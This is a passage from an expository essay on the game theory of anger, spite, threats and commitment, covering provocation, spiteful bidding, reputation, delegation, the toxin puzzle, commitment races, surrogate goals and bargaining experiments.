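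An exploitable player may also never meet an opponent who can exploit him. Exploitability measures how a strategy does in the worst case, and Davis (2015) notes that it can be a poor guide to how the strategy does against a variety of opponents. A60 lost only 93 to the near-equilibrium program, though a specialist could take 2,170 from it.

Poker players are said to be "on tilt" when a bad loss spoils their judgement. *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (Smith, Levere and Kurtzman, 2009) found that experienced players typically played less cautiously after losing a big pot, apparently hoping to win the money back. Their opponents may well have profited, but the change in style doesn't establish that. Some of the players may have been too cautious before the loss, and an opponent has to notice the change and adjust to it before it passes. A small advantage also takes a long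 time to show up in the results. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a player who is better by a hundredth of a bet per hand needs more than a million hands to be 95 per cent sure of finishing ahead.

### Provoking two sides at once

Outside zero-sum games, a third party can sometimes gain by setting two others against each other. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models two leaders who each choose a hawkish or a dovish action without being sure of the other's preferences. Before they choose, an extremist sends a public message. The message is cheap talk, meaning that it does not directly change anyone's payoff or commit anyone to an action.

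The effect depends on how the leaders respond when they expect aggression. In some conflicts, each side is more inclined to act aggressively if it expects the other to do so. Economists call such actions strategic complements. Suppose two governments can each arm or stay calm. If both stay calm, each gets 10, and if both arm, each gets 4. If only one arms, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks the other will arm with probability *q*, it expects 10(1 − *q*) from staying calm and 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q* from arming, so it stays calm if *q* is at most a third.

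If a militant's speech raises each side's estimate from 20 per cent to 40 per cent, both governments arm and each gets 4 instead of 10. Even a speech that contains no news can have this effect, because if each government thinks the other will treat it as a cue to arm, its own best response is to arm too. Baliga and Sjöström call this sort of escalation a "fear-spiral" and show that it leaves both leaders worse off.

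Both governments in this example are purely instrumental and arm because they don't want to be caught unprepared, so the fact that someone can provoke them into a conflict is not in itself evidence that emotions make anyone exploitable. But emotions can make provocation easier. Suppose one government dreads being caught unprepared and values that outcome at −4 instead of 0. It now stays calm only if *q* is 20 per cent or less. A speech that raised both governments' estimates to 25 per cent would make the frightened government arm, but not a calculating one. If the calculating government foresees this, it has to arm as well. Both then get 4, so the fear leaves both governments worse off.

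The extremist needs a reason to want a conflict that neither leader wants. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* quotes Baliga and Sjöström on the November 2008 attack in Mumbai, which came when Pakistan's president wanted better relations with India. They suggest that militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service were inflaming the conflict partly because it relieved pressure on extremists at home.

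This kind of provocation fails if expecting aggression makes each side back down, as in the game of chicken. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. A hawkish extremist who alarms both sides makes them both more likely to back down, which is the opposite of what he wants. Baliga and Sjöström show that he has no power in such a conflict.

A pacifist has power in a conflict like chicken, but not in one driven by mutual fear. According to Baliga and Sjöström, his message can make one side back down, which hurts that side and helps the other. With the earlier payoffs for chicken, a driver who listens to him and swerves gets $3, while the other goes straight and gets $17. A driver who never swerves can't be persuaded this way, though he may have other problems.

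### Bidding out of spite

A spiteful person will accept a loss to harm someone else, and a rival who knows this can try to cause the loss while avoiding the harm. A second-price auction is a simple example. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A purely instrumental bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to him, because his bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays if he does. If two such bidders value the item at 10 and 6, the first wins, pays 6 and gains 4.

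Now suppose the second bidder hates the first and bids 9.9. The first bidder still wins, but his gain falls from 4 to 0.1, at no cost to the spiteful bidder. However, if the first bidder knows this in advance, he can bid 9. The spiteful bidder then wins and pays 9 for something worth 6 to him. He loses 3, where a purely instrumental bidder in his position would have lost nothing, and the first bidder gives up only the 0.1 he would have gained.

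A purely instrumental rival wouldn't set this trap in a one-off auction, though, because he would do better by bidding 10 and gaining 0.1. A rival would set it only if he were a little spiteful himself or expected further auctions against the same person. If the loss persuades the spiteful bidder to go back to bidding 6, the rival gains 4 in the next auction, far more than the 0.1 he gave up. The rival may also benefit if the spiteful bidder merely fears a trap. A spiteful bidder who suspects a bid of 9 might cut his own bid to 8.9, and if the rival bids 10 after all, the rival gains 1.1 instead of 0.1.

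The seller benefits whichever of them comes off worse. She gets 9.9 if the spite succeeds and 9 if it backfires, but only 6 from two bidders who don't care about each other. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, studied this more generally with bidders who maximise

(1 − α) × own profit − α × rivals' profit.

A purely self-interested bidder has an α of zero. In the standard model, such bidders bring the seller the same average revenue in a second-price auction as in a first-price auction, where the winner pays his own bid. Brandt and colleagues found that even slight spite makes the second-price auction more lucrative. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) had reached a similar conclusion. A seller who knows that two bidders are feuding therefore has a good reason to invite both.

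Search engines have sold advertising under a related rule, where each advertiser pays an amount set by the next bid down. Zhou and Lukose (2007) describe "vindictive bidding", in which an advertiser raises his bid to make the one above him pay more, without paying more himself. The vindictive bidder faces the same danger as the spiteful bidder in the example, because the advertiser above can drop just below him and leave him with the expensive slot.

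### When spite pays

The auction example counts only each person's own money. Spite can be worthwhile if the goal is to finish ahead of someone else. In the sharing game, an avenger who has suffered a grab has $3 and the grabber has $17. If he punishes her, he gives up his $3 and both end with nothing. Suppose whoever finishes with more money also wins a prize, with a coin toss to settle a tie. Punishing her now gives him a 50 per cent chance of a prize he would otherwise have lost, so even a purely instrumental agent would do it if the prize were more than $6.

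Small populations have a similar effect. Suppose a trait spreads if the people who have it do better than the average of everyone else. Someone who pays *c* to destroy *h* of another person's payoff lowers his own payoff by *c* and the average of the other *N* − 1 people by *h*/(*N* − 1). He comes out ahead if *h*/*c* is greater than *N* − 1. At the sharing game's rate of $3 to destroy $17, this works in a population of up to six. In a large city, the same act barely changes the average, so he ends up about $3 behind.

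Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, list small populations among the known conditions for spite, and describe another condition that works in large populations. In their version of the ultimatum game, everyone plays both roles, and a spiteful player offers 10 per cent of the sum but refuses any offer below 50 per cent. Some players are also prejudiced, and when two of them meet, each raises a low offer and lowers a high demand. Both changes are larger when the players are more prejudiced.

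Two prejudiced and spiteful people can't agree until that amount reaches 20 percentage points, when one offers the 30 per cent that the other demands. In Patra and colleagues' simulations, spite abruptly becomes the dominant behaviour once prejudice passes a threshold, probably because spiteful people can then agree with each other while still refusing low offers from everyone else.

Whether evolution favours spite depends on the details of the model, though. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, builds on a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which a player's score is his own payoff minus β times the other player's. β measures spite, from 0 (none) to 1 (maximum). Karev let players with different values of β compete in several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the version described earlier, where mutual defection gives each player 1, spite died out. In a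 version where mutual defection gives each player −2, maximum spite won. In another, selection favoured no particular level of spite.

The case where everyone defects helps explain the first two results. If mutual defection gives each player 1, a player's score is 1 − β, which is highest with no spite (β = 0). If it gives each player −2, his score is −2(1 − β), which is highest at maximum spite (β = 1) because he gets full credit for his opponent's loss, though he still loses 2 in material terms. The model shows when spite does best in a world that already rewards people for their rivals' losses, as competition for customers or promotion may do, but it doesn't show that spite makes anyone richer.

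### The price of a fixed goal

Whoever controls the thing a goal-fixated agent wants can overcharge the agent for it, even if the agent has no ill will toward anyone and no temper to provoke. Suppose a man will give anything to get back the farm where he grew up. He has $100,000. The farm would bring him $30,000 in income, and the owner could sell it to someone else for $20,000. If she knows how he feels and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, she asks for $100,000 and he pays. A purely instrumental buyer would have paid no more than $30,000, so the man's fixation has cost him at least $70,000.

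This man loses because the owner knows he can't refuse a bad offer, unlike the stubborn responder in the ultimatum game, who gains from being known to refuse them. How much he loses depends on who makes the offer. If he could make the only offer, he could propose slightly more than $20,000, and a purely instrumental owner would accept. He does worse if another buyer competes with him. If a cousin with $80,000 has the same fixation, an auction would push the price up to $80,000 even if the owner knew nothing about either of them.

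Once he has the farm, offers of anything else don't sway him. A developer could offer him $500,000 for it or threaten to ruin his other business, and he would still refuse to sell. Refusing might leave him much poorer than a calculating owner who took the money. But a bank that could seize the farm could get almost anything else he owned by threatening to take it.

Even an unlikely threat is enough to exploit a goal-fixated owner. Suppose a neighbour hints that the farmhouse might burn down, which would wipe out the farm's $30,000 of income. If paying her would remove a 1 per cent chance of a fire, a purely instrumental owner would pay at most $300. He might well pay nothing, since she would gain nothing by starting a fire after he had refused. But an owner who won't give up the farm for any amount of money won't accept a 1 per cent chance of losing it to save money either, so he pays whatever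 she asks. She can then repeat the threat every year until he has no money left.

He can avoid some of this by hiding what he wants. If he sends a stranger to buy the farm, the owner has no reason to ask for more than she would ask of anyone else.

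## Theory: whether a calculating agent can get the same protection

A man who sends a stranger to buy a farm has planned around his own weakness, and someone who can plan that well may not need strong feelings. In the sharing game, player 2 ends with $13 if player 1 believes that he would punish a grab, and with $3 if she doesn't. A calm player 2 can work this out too, and he could build a reputation for taking revenge, hire someone vengeful, or change himself until he really would take revenge. If any of these takes little enough money or effort, the argument for anger shows only that commitment is useful, and anger is one of several ways to commit.

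Scowling costs least, but a scowl stops working once enough calm people have learned to fake it. The other methods need more explanation.

### Reputation

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) described a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both, and later competitors see what it did. Selten showed that game theory implies the chain should not fight even the first few competitors, although doing so seems an obvious way to scare off the rest.

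Suppose the same player 2 plays the sharing game against five different player 1s in turn. In the last encounter, punishing a grab would cost him $3 and there is no later player to deter, so he accepts and she grabs. In the fourth, everyone already knows how the fifth will go, so punishing would again gain him nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier encounter, and he ends with $3 in all five. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a long record of punishing wouldn't help him, because the next challenger would still be certain that he was about to accept.

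In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) removed that certainty by supposing that challengers see a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. In the sharing game, the equivalent is a small chance that player 2 is an avenger. A calculating player 2 now has a reason to punish early grabs, because accepting even one would reveal that he is not an avenger.

In the last encounter, player 1 shares only if she puts the chance of an avenger above 10/17, or about 59 per cent, as before. The second-last challenger shares at a lower estimate, because a calculating player 2 might punish her to impress the last one. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, he does so just often enough that the last challenger, having seen a punishment, puts the chance of an avenger at exactly 10/17. For that estimate to be correct, the overall chance of punishment must equal the second-last challenger's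 own estimate divided by 10/17. She shares if the chance of punishment is above 10/17, so her estimate has to be above (10/17)², or about 35 per cent. Each extra encounter multiplies the threshold by 10/17 again.

| Encounters left | Chance of an avenger that deters the next challenger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% |
| 2 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 20.4% |
| 4 | 12.0% |
| 5 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

Suppose challengers think there is an 8 per cent chance that the player is a real avenger, and there are 20 encounters. The first 16 challengers share, which gives a calculating player $208. He then averages $3 from each of the last four, for a total of $220, compared with $60 if everyone had been sure he was calculating. A real avenger does slightly worse. He also gets $208 from the first 16, but averages only about $9.71 in total from the last four, because he keeps punishing when it no longer pays.

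Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result with challengers who suspect that they have misunderstood the chain and that it may follow a simple rule, such as always fighting. As that suspicion shrinks towards zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the prospect of one still deters challengers. Kreps and Wilson add that the result can hold even if every challenger knows that player 2 is calculating, as long as they aren't sure that the others know it.

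However, reputation protects the calculating agent only if he cares enough about later encounters. Punishing a grab costs him $3 now and can save him $10 in each encounter that follows. Kreps and Wilson's conditions imply that he accepts the first grab if he values each encounter at less than 3/13 (about 23 per cent) of the one before. He also has no protection against a stranger if nobody else will hear about the dispute, whereas a visible avenger is still protected.

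Reputation may also depend on there being some players who really enjoy fighting. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) replaces the player who enjoys fighting with a calculating one who can bind himself in advance to a plan. Challengers receive a report of the plan that is almost always accurate, yet every challenger grabs and nobody punishes her.

In the last encounter where the plan requires punishment, a player who wasn't bound would accept, since punishing would gain him nothing later. The challenger therefore risks punishment only in the unlikely case that he is bound, so she grabs. The bound player can foresee this, and he would save $3 by leaving that punishment out of his plan. An earlier punishment then becomes the last one, and he would drop it for the same reason. The report doesn't help him, because challengers think they already know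 which plan a calculating player would choose, and they dismiss any report of a different plan as an error.

Real people would probably trust a reliable report over their own theory of what a rational player does. Adolph and Wolfstetter also concede that commitment might regain its value if plans could involve chance. Still, their result suggests that calculating agents who rely on a fearsome reputation benefit partly from the fact that other people really do have tempers.

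Reputation works less well when both sides have one to protect. Suppose player 2 meets the same player 1 every time, and player 1 might be someone who grabs no matter how much she loses by it. With ten encounters left, resisting costs player 2 $3 a round, and he would gain about $100 over the rest of the game if she gave up. In a simplified version of Kreps and Wilson's model, about a 3 per cent chance that she gives up in the next round is enough to keep him fighting. She loses $7 a round and would also gain about $100 if he gave up, so she keeps fighting for about a 7 per cent chance that he does. Two calculating players can therefore hurt each other for a long time, and on average neither does better than by giving in at once.

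### Delegation

Player 2 can instead let someone else decide. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) mentions two traditional choices: people known to be eager to punish, and machines that retaliate automatically. Suppose player 2 pays a well-known avenger $1 to decide how to respond to a grab. Player 1 sees this and shares, and player 2 keeps $12. This is $1 less than an avenger would have had, but he stays calm in the rest of his life. The house seller could likewise have hired a bad-tempered estate agent and dealt calmly with his neighbour's fence himself.

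A calculating delegate is less reliable. Adolph and Wolfstetter mention managers whose contracts give them strong incentives to fight competitors. Suppose player 2's delegate loses his $1 fee if he accepts a grab. Once player 1 has grabbed, player 2 would rather pay the fee anyway and have the delegate accept, because player 2 would then keep $2 of the $3. The delegate has no reason to object. Player 1 can foresee this new deal, so the contract deters her only if player 2 and the delegate can't rewrite it.

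A delegate who wants revenge solves this problem but may cause others. An opponent can provoke him, and he may punish someone who grabbed by mistake. A machine can't lose its temper or take a bribe, but it will retaliate after a false alarm unless its designers have prevented that. Player 2 can limit the damage by giving the delegate control over only this decision, whereas people can't limit their own anger to a single decision.

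### Meaning a threat

If player 2 has nobody to hire and no later challengers to impress, he might still decide to punish a grab and mean it. Kavka argued that a rational person may be unable to form such an intention. In his example, a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because the enemy would probably find out about a bluff. But if the attack came, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity.

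Kavka concluded that it would be right for the nation's leader to form the intention to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong. But a rational and good leader can't form that intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. She might therefore have a duty to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education, until she cared more about retribution than about innocent lives. A vengeful leader can form the intention as he is, since he already wants to retaliate. Kavka thought that real cases would be rare, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

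*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) poses the problem without a moral question or an opponent. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will be in your account before you are due to drink. You are free to change your mind after that. The contract forbids hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

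You would drink the toxin for $1 million, but by tomorrow afternoon drinking it will gain you nothing. You know this tonight, so you can't seriously intend to drink it. Kavka argues that reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. Player 2 has the same problem. He stands to gain $10 by intending to punish a grab, but once Player 1 has grabbed, he will be $3 better off not punishing her.

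The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a threat, it is also rational to carry it out. Suppose player 2's threat prevents a grab 90 per cent of the time. If he adopts it and sticks to it, he averages 0.9 × $13, or $11.70, compared with $3 without it. Gauthier thought that the occasional punishment is part of the plan that yields the $11.70, so player 2 needs no separate reason for it. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed with Gauthier on this point, while David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed with Kavka.

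Gauthier applied similar reasoning to cooperation in his book *Morals by Agreement*. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire a disposition to deal morally with people who share that disposition, and then rational to act on it.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives the example of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each does better if they help each other than if they harvest alone. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the first farmer honestly assures him that he will return the help. The first farmer would do best by giving an honest assurance and then breaking it, but Gauthier points out that he can't plan to do this, because an assurance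 he planned to break wouldn't be honest. The best plan he can choose is to give his word and keep it, and Gauthier thinks this gives him a reason to help when the time comes.

By then Gauthier no longer defended threats, only assurances. A farmer who keeps his word is still better off than if he had harvested alone. But if player 2 threatens to punish a grab, fails to deter it and then carries out the threat, he ends with nothing, when he would have had $3 without the threat.

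Derek Parfit accepted that an agent may gain by becoming someone who would carry out his own threats or ignore other people's, but denied that this makes it rational to do so when the time comes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer move him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit held that taking the drug was rational, but that what the man does while drugged is not. Gauthier considers a similar objector, who he suggests in a footnote might be Parfit. This objector says the farmer may have good reason to convince himself that he ought to return the help, even though that belief is false.

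I think Parfit has the stronger argument about the moment of action. Once player 1 has grabbed, player 2 would lose $3 by refusing it, even though the threat was a good bet earlier. Brams and Kilgour, who use game theory to study deterrence, make the related criticism that Gauthier's calculation is sensible only if a prior commitment ensures that the threatener will follow through.

An agent who would punish a grab, and whose opponent can tell, gets $13 whether or not we call him rational. The dispute between Gauthier and Parfit over his rationality matters more for how a calm agent could become like this. If Gauthier's 1984 view is right, good reasoning alone can produce the disposition whenever the agent needs it. If Parfit is right, the agent has to change himself by other means, such as a drug or a re-education programme, before the threat arrives. Either way, he is no longer a purely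 instrumental agent, because he would give up $3 for nothing.

### Choosing a policy

An agent might get the benefits of anger without the feeling if it chose a general policy and stuck to it, instead of deciding case by case. Decision theorists who favour this approach sometimes call it "updateless", because the agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Such an agent would punish someone for taking its share even when punishing no longer helps. It would get no pleasure from revenge, and an insult with no other consequences wouldn't affect it.

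A calculating agent could also choose the cheapest policy that works. Suppose player 2 leaves the decision to a device that punishes 60 per cent of grabs at random, and player 1 knows it. She expects 0.4 × $17, or $6.80, from grabbing, so she shares and gets $7. If someone grabs from him by mistake, he loses $1.80 on average, while an avenger would lose $3.

The same approach suggests refusing to give in to threats. Suppose a blackmailer can commit himself to destroying $8 of a shopkeeper's $10 unless she pays him $4. Carrying out the threat would cost him $1. A shopkeeper who considers only the future will pay, because $6 is better than $2. If she is known to refuse, the blackmailer has nothing to gain by threatening her, and she keeps her $10. But if he threatens her anyway, she ends with $2. Compared with paying, refusing gains her $4 each time it prevents a threat and loses her $4 each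 time it doesn't, so she comes out ahead only if it prevents more than half of the threats she would otherwise have faced.

Parfit described a much worse case, in which two people share an island and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The victim would gain by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. But Parfit thought that if the other man still made a threat he was certain to carry out, ignoring it would be irrational because it would kill them both.

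The policy also requires the shopkeeper to recognize threats. Suppose her supplier says he will stop delivering unless she pays more. If he loses money at the current price, he would stop even if he had no hope of changing her mind, and by refusing on principle she would lose a supplier for no reason. If he is making a profit and hopes to frighten her, refusing may be wise. She can't see his accounts, so a blackmailer will try to look like a supplier who is losing money.

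### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019), written out of concern about future AI systems, describes how both sides may race to bind themselves. An agent that cares about consequences will give way to an opponent who is already committed, so each side wants to commit first, possibly before it has thought carefully about what it is committing to.

Finding out more can be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, a driver who sees that his opponent has thrown away the steering wheel has to swerve. If he had thrown away his own wheel without looking, and his opponent had been watching, the opponent would have swerved. So a calculating driver may prefer to throw away his wheel without looking.

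Suppose the drivers in chicken are all calculating and none of them is angry. With the earlier payoffs, each can either throw away his steering wheel at the start or wait to see what the other does. The sums are the same as for the population of stubborn drivers, so 49 per cent of meetings again end in a crash and each driver again averages $5.10.

A driver could commit less rigidly, for example by going straight unless the other has already thrown away his steering wheel. This avoids the crash, but whoever commits first wins, so both still have a reason to hurry. Both drivers would do better if they could agree to keep their wheels, or toss a coin, before either could commit, so time to talk would help them more than faster reactions.

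### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann's *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018) proposes a way to make threats less harmful even if they keep happening. An agent could add a new goal to its existing ones and care about it enough that an extortionist would threaten that goal instead of anything valuable. One example is the goal of preventing platinum spheres of one exact diameter from existing. If the threat fails and the extortionist carries it out, the result is a platinum sphere, which hurts nobody.

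Suppose a farmer's neighbour threatens to burn down his farmhouse, which would cost him $30,000. He buys a $20 garden statue and somehow makes himself care about it exactly as much as the farmhouse. The neighbour can now threaten to smash the statue instead, and she can expect as much money as before with less risk of prison. If he refuses to pay and she smashes it, he loses $20 in material terms.

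This works only if she believes that he cares about the statue and he responds to threats against it just as he would have responded to threats against the farmhouse. She will go back to threatening the farmhouse if he gives in less readily. If he gives in more readily, or if the statue is so easy to smash that she threatens him more often, he may pay out more than he saves. He must also not spend too much on guarding it. If he always pays, the statue gains him nothing, because it only reduces the damage from threats that someone carries out.

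A purely instrumental farmer also has the problem that he doesn't care about the statue. Once she threatens it, he would rather lose $20 than pay her thousands, and if she knows this, she won't bother threatening it. He has to make himself care about the statue or appoint a delegate who will act as if he does. Surrogate goals therefore depend on the same ability to bind oneself as ordinary threats do.

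Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a more general version with delegates in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. They call it "safe" if the people who send the delegates can be sure of this without knowing how the delegates will play.

Suppose two owners send drivers to play chicken for them. The owners fit both cars with bumpers, so a crash leaves each owner with $2 instead of nothing, but they tell the drivers to treat a crash as if it still paid nothing. The drivers face the same choices, so they should swerve just as often as before. If 49 per cent of meetings still end in a crash, each owner's average rises from $5.10 to $6.08. The owners don't need to know that percentage, because the change helps them whenever there is a crash and makes no difference otherwise.

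The instructions matter more than the bumpers. If the drivers knew that a crash was worth $2 and acted on it, they would be less afraid of crashing. By the same calculation as before, each would refuse to swerve 87.5 per cent of the time instead of 70, and the average would fall to about $3.88, which is less than the owners got without bumpers. Each owner also gains by secretly telling his own driver the truth, if the other driver can see that this driver has become bolder. The arrangement therefore needs instructions that both sides can check, and delegates who play two games the same way if the games differ only in what the outcomes are called.

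The owners may also disagree about which improvement to make. If one kind of bumper would leave the first owner with $3 and the second with $1 after a crash, and another kind would do the reverse, each owner will want a different kind. They then have a new bargaining problem, in which either can threaten to refuse bumpers altogether unless he gets his way.

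## Experiments: anger and threats in bargaining

Bargaining experiments test whether real people will give up money to punish someone who takes from them, and whether anyone can tell beforehand who will do it, both of which theorists can simply assume.

### Threats in the sharing game

Dufwenberg and colleagues had 294 people play the sharing game at a laboratory in Virginia. Each person kept the same role for 20 rounds and played each one with a randomly chosen, anonymous partner. Everyone received the money from a single round picked at random. In half of the sessions, player 2 could send player 1 a short message. The cost of punishing a grab varied from $1 to $5, and the payoffs used so far come from the $3 version. Half of the rounds used a longer game, in which player 1 had to grab twice before player 2 could respond, and player 2 could send any message only after the first grab.

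Across both games, player 1 shared 40.76 per cent of the time when player 2 had to stay silent and 58.20 per cent of the time when player 2 could write. In the shorter game, the results depended heavily on the cost of punishing.

| Cost of punishing | Player 1 shared, no messages | Player 1 shared, messages | Grabs punished, no messages | Grabs punished, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 68% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
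| $2 | 65% | 75% | 48% | 50% |
| $3 | 35% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| $4 | 14% | 35% | 23% | 24% |
| $5 | 8% | 25% | 8% | 20% |

Without messages, people punished most grabs when it cost them $1 and hardly any when it cost them $5, so a fairly low cost was enough to stop most of them from punishing.

In the $1 version, player 2 got $11 if player 1 shared. A purely instrumental player 2 would have ended up with $1, but the real ones averaged about $7.60 without messages. In the $5 version, a purely instrumental player 2 would have ended up with $5, and the real ones averaged about $5.45. Some player 1s may have shared out of kindness, so anger may not explain the whole difference. But anger seems to protect people much better when acting on it costs little. Revenge cost at most $5 in this experiment, and most people already balked at that, so it would be risky to assume that they would act on their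 anger if thousands of dollars were at stake.

About 54 per cent of the messages contained a threat. In the shorter game, player 1 shared after 65.84 per cent of threats, compared with 46.42 per cent of other messages. When she grabbed, player 2 punished her 43.07 per cent of the time after a threat and 17.65 per cent after another message. Threats also worked on people who had already begun to grab. In the longer game, 54.87 per cent of the player 1s who received a threat after their first grab went no further, compared with 34.14 per cent of those who received a different message.

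However, player 2s chose whether to threaten, and those who sent more threats also described themselves as more willing to punish unfair offers. Perhaps they were already more prone to anger, and sending threats didn't add to it. The overall punishment rate seems to support this, because it was almost the same without messages (30.25 per cent) as with them (30.30 per cent). If having a threat ignored made player 2s angrier, we might expect more punishment with messages.

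The overall rate could be misleading, though, because threats deterred many grabs, and the victims of the remaining grabs were more often people who hadn't made a threat. Dufwenberg and colleagues also asked player 2s in advance how likely they were to punish a grab. In the shorter game, the average answer was 38 per cent without messages and 45 per cent with them. Threats therefore probably reveal tempers a little and also strengthen them a little.

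There is better evidence that threats affected the people who received them. Player 1s reported their plans before and after reading the message, and in the shorter game they became more likely to share after a threat but not after any other kind of message. They may have overestimated the risk of punishment. After reading their messages, they put the chance of it at 60 per cent on average, while player 2s punished only 28 per cent of grabs. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because people grab when they expect to go unpunished, but 57 per cent of the threats that player 1s ignored were not carried out.

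This made bluffing profitable. Suppose every round had used the $3 payoffs and player 1s had responded to threats as they did in the shorter game. A player 2 who always threatened and never punished would have averaged about $9.58. One who carried out his threats as often as real threateners did would have averaged $9.14, and one who behaved like the people who sent other messages would have averaged $7.36. Players got a new anonymous partner each round, so nobody could find out who was bluffing.

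*Promises and Punishment* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) avoids the problem of people choosing whether to threaten, because the person who might punish doesn't write the message. Its 200 participants played a game in which an investor can put $5 into a joint project, bringing the total to $20. Her partner then shares the proceeds or takes most of them. In one version, she gets $13 if he shares. If he doesn't, she can accept $3 or destroy everything. Investors punished more often when their partners had broken a promise to share. This fits the idea that higher hopes make people more willing to retaliate, although people may also punish a liar for the lie itself.

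### Who refuses a low offer

The ultimatum game gives people a similar chance to act on their anger. In *Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014), 131 pairs played it for €9 at a laboratory in Tilburg, and the proposer could offer the responder either €5 or €2. All 62 responders who were offered €5 accepted, while 20 of the 69 who were offered €2 refused.

Even with these refusals, low offers earned proposers more on average. Proposers who offered €2 kept €7 if the responder accepted and nothing if the responder refused, for an average of about €4.97, compared with €4 for those who offered €5. The 20 responders who refused lost €2 each.

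Responders who refused low offers might have done better if proposers had been able to recognise them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues photographed the responders with neutral expressions before the game. They later showed observers in Amsterdam pairs of these photographs, each pairing someone who had refused €2 with someone who had accepted it. The observers identified the refuser almost 55 per cent of the time. With short silent videos they managed 51.7 per cent, which was not significantly better than guessing. Their accuracy was highest, at about 60 per cent, for the quarter of refusers who had become angriest at their low offers.

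An accuracy of 55 per cent would probably not have changed many offers. A proposer who wants money should offer €5 only if he thinks the chance of a refusal is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Since 29 per cent of responders refused, he would have to judge faces correctly about 65 per cent of the time before an angry-looking face raised his estimate that far. The photographs may have contained a good enough clue, because the people who refused tended to have less symmetrical faces. An observer who always picked the less symmetrical face would have been right 69 per cent of the time. But with only 20 refusers, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

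Proposers may also look for the wrong signs. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe an experiment by Jaschke and others in which proposers saw photographs of the responders before making their offers. Dominant-looking responders would accept less than others, but proposers didn't adjust their offers accordingly. They offered more to responders who looked trustworthy, although these responders did not require higher offers.

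Anger can also make people refuse offers when refusing can't hurt anyone else. Van Leeuwen and colleagues mention a 2009 study by Yamagishi and others in which responders turned down low offers even when this reduced only their own payoff. A proposer who knows that a refusal won't reduce his share can offer almost nothing. An angry responder then gets nothing, while a calculating one takes the small sum. This is a clear case of exploitation through anger, though the angry responder loses little. The effect may also be short-lived, since Grimm and Mengel found in 2011 that a delay reduces refusals.

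### Looking angry

In many other experiments, participants bargain with a computer program that is presented as a person and sends messages expressing feelings. This lets the experimenters vary the feelings expressed while keeping the offers the same.

Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations*, used this method and found that people conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. The participants exchanged offers with the program for six rounds and received its reactions. When it seemed angry, they concluded that it had a higher minimum and lowered their demands to meet it. They did so even though they became angry themselves, which might have made them stubborn.

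Angry faces seem to work by making doubtful demands believable. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) had the scowling actress in the ultimatum game demand either 70 per cent or an even split. Her scowl raised offers only when she demanded 70 per cent. When she demanded an even split, proposers offered the same amount on average whether she looked angry or neutral. They had little reason to doubt that she would refuse less than half, because real responders often do. If the scowl had simply frightened people or made them want to please her, it should have raised offers for both demands.

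### When anger backfires

If people give in to an angry opponent because they think he has a high minimum, anger should stop working when they can lower that minimum or ignore it. *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining* (van Dijk, van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) tested this in three experiments with students at Leiden University.

Each student was the proposer in an ultimatum game over 100 chips with a fictitious recipient. Beforehand, the student answered questions about negotiating, and the experimenters said that the recipient had read the answers and typed a reaction. Half of the students saw an angry reaction and half saw a happy one. To make the reaction seem sincere, the experimenters also said that the recipient hadn't expected anyone to pass it on.

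| Situation | Average offer to an angry recipient | Average offer to a happy recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer could only make an offer | 57.65 | 53.67 |
| Proposer could also send a message, but a lie would have been obvious | 62.04 | 56.50 |
| Proposer could also lie without the recipient knowing | 49.96 | 57.58 |
| Refusal destroyed everything | 47.52 | 47.67 |
| Refusal destroyed only 10 per cent | 32.56 | 45.21 |

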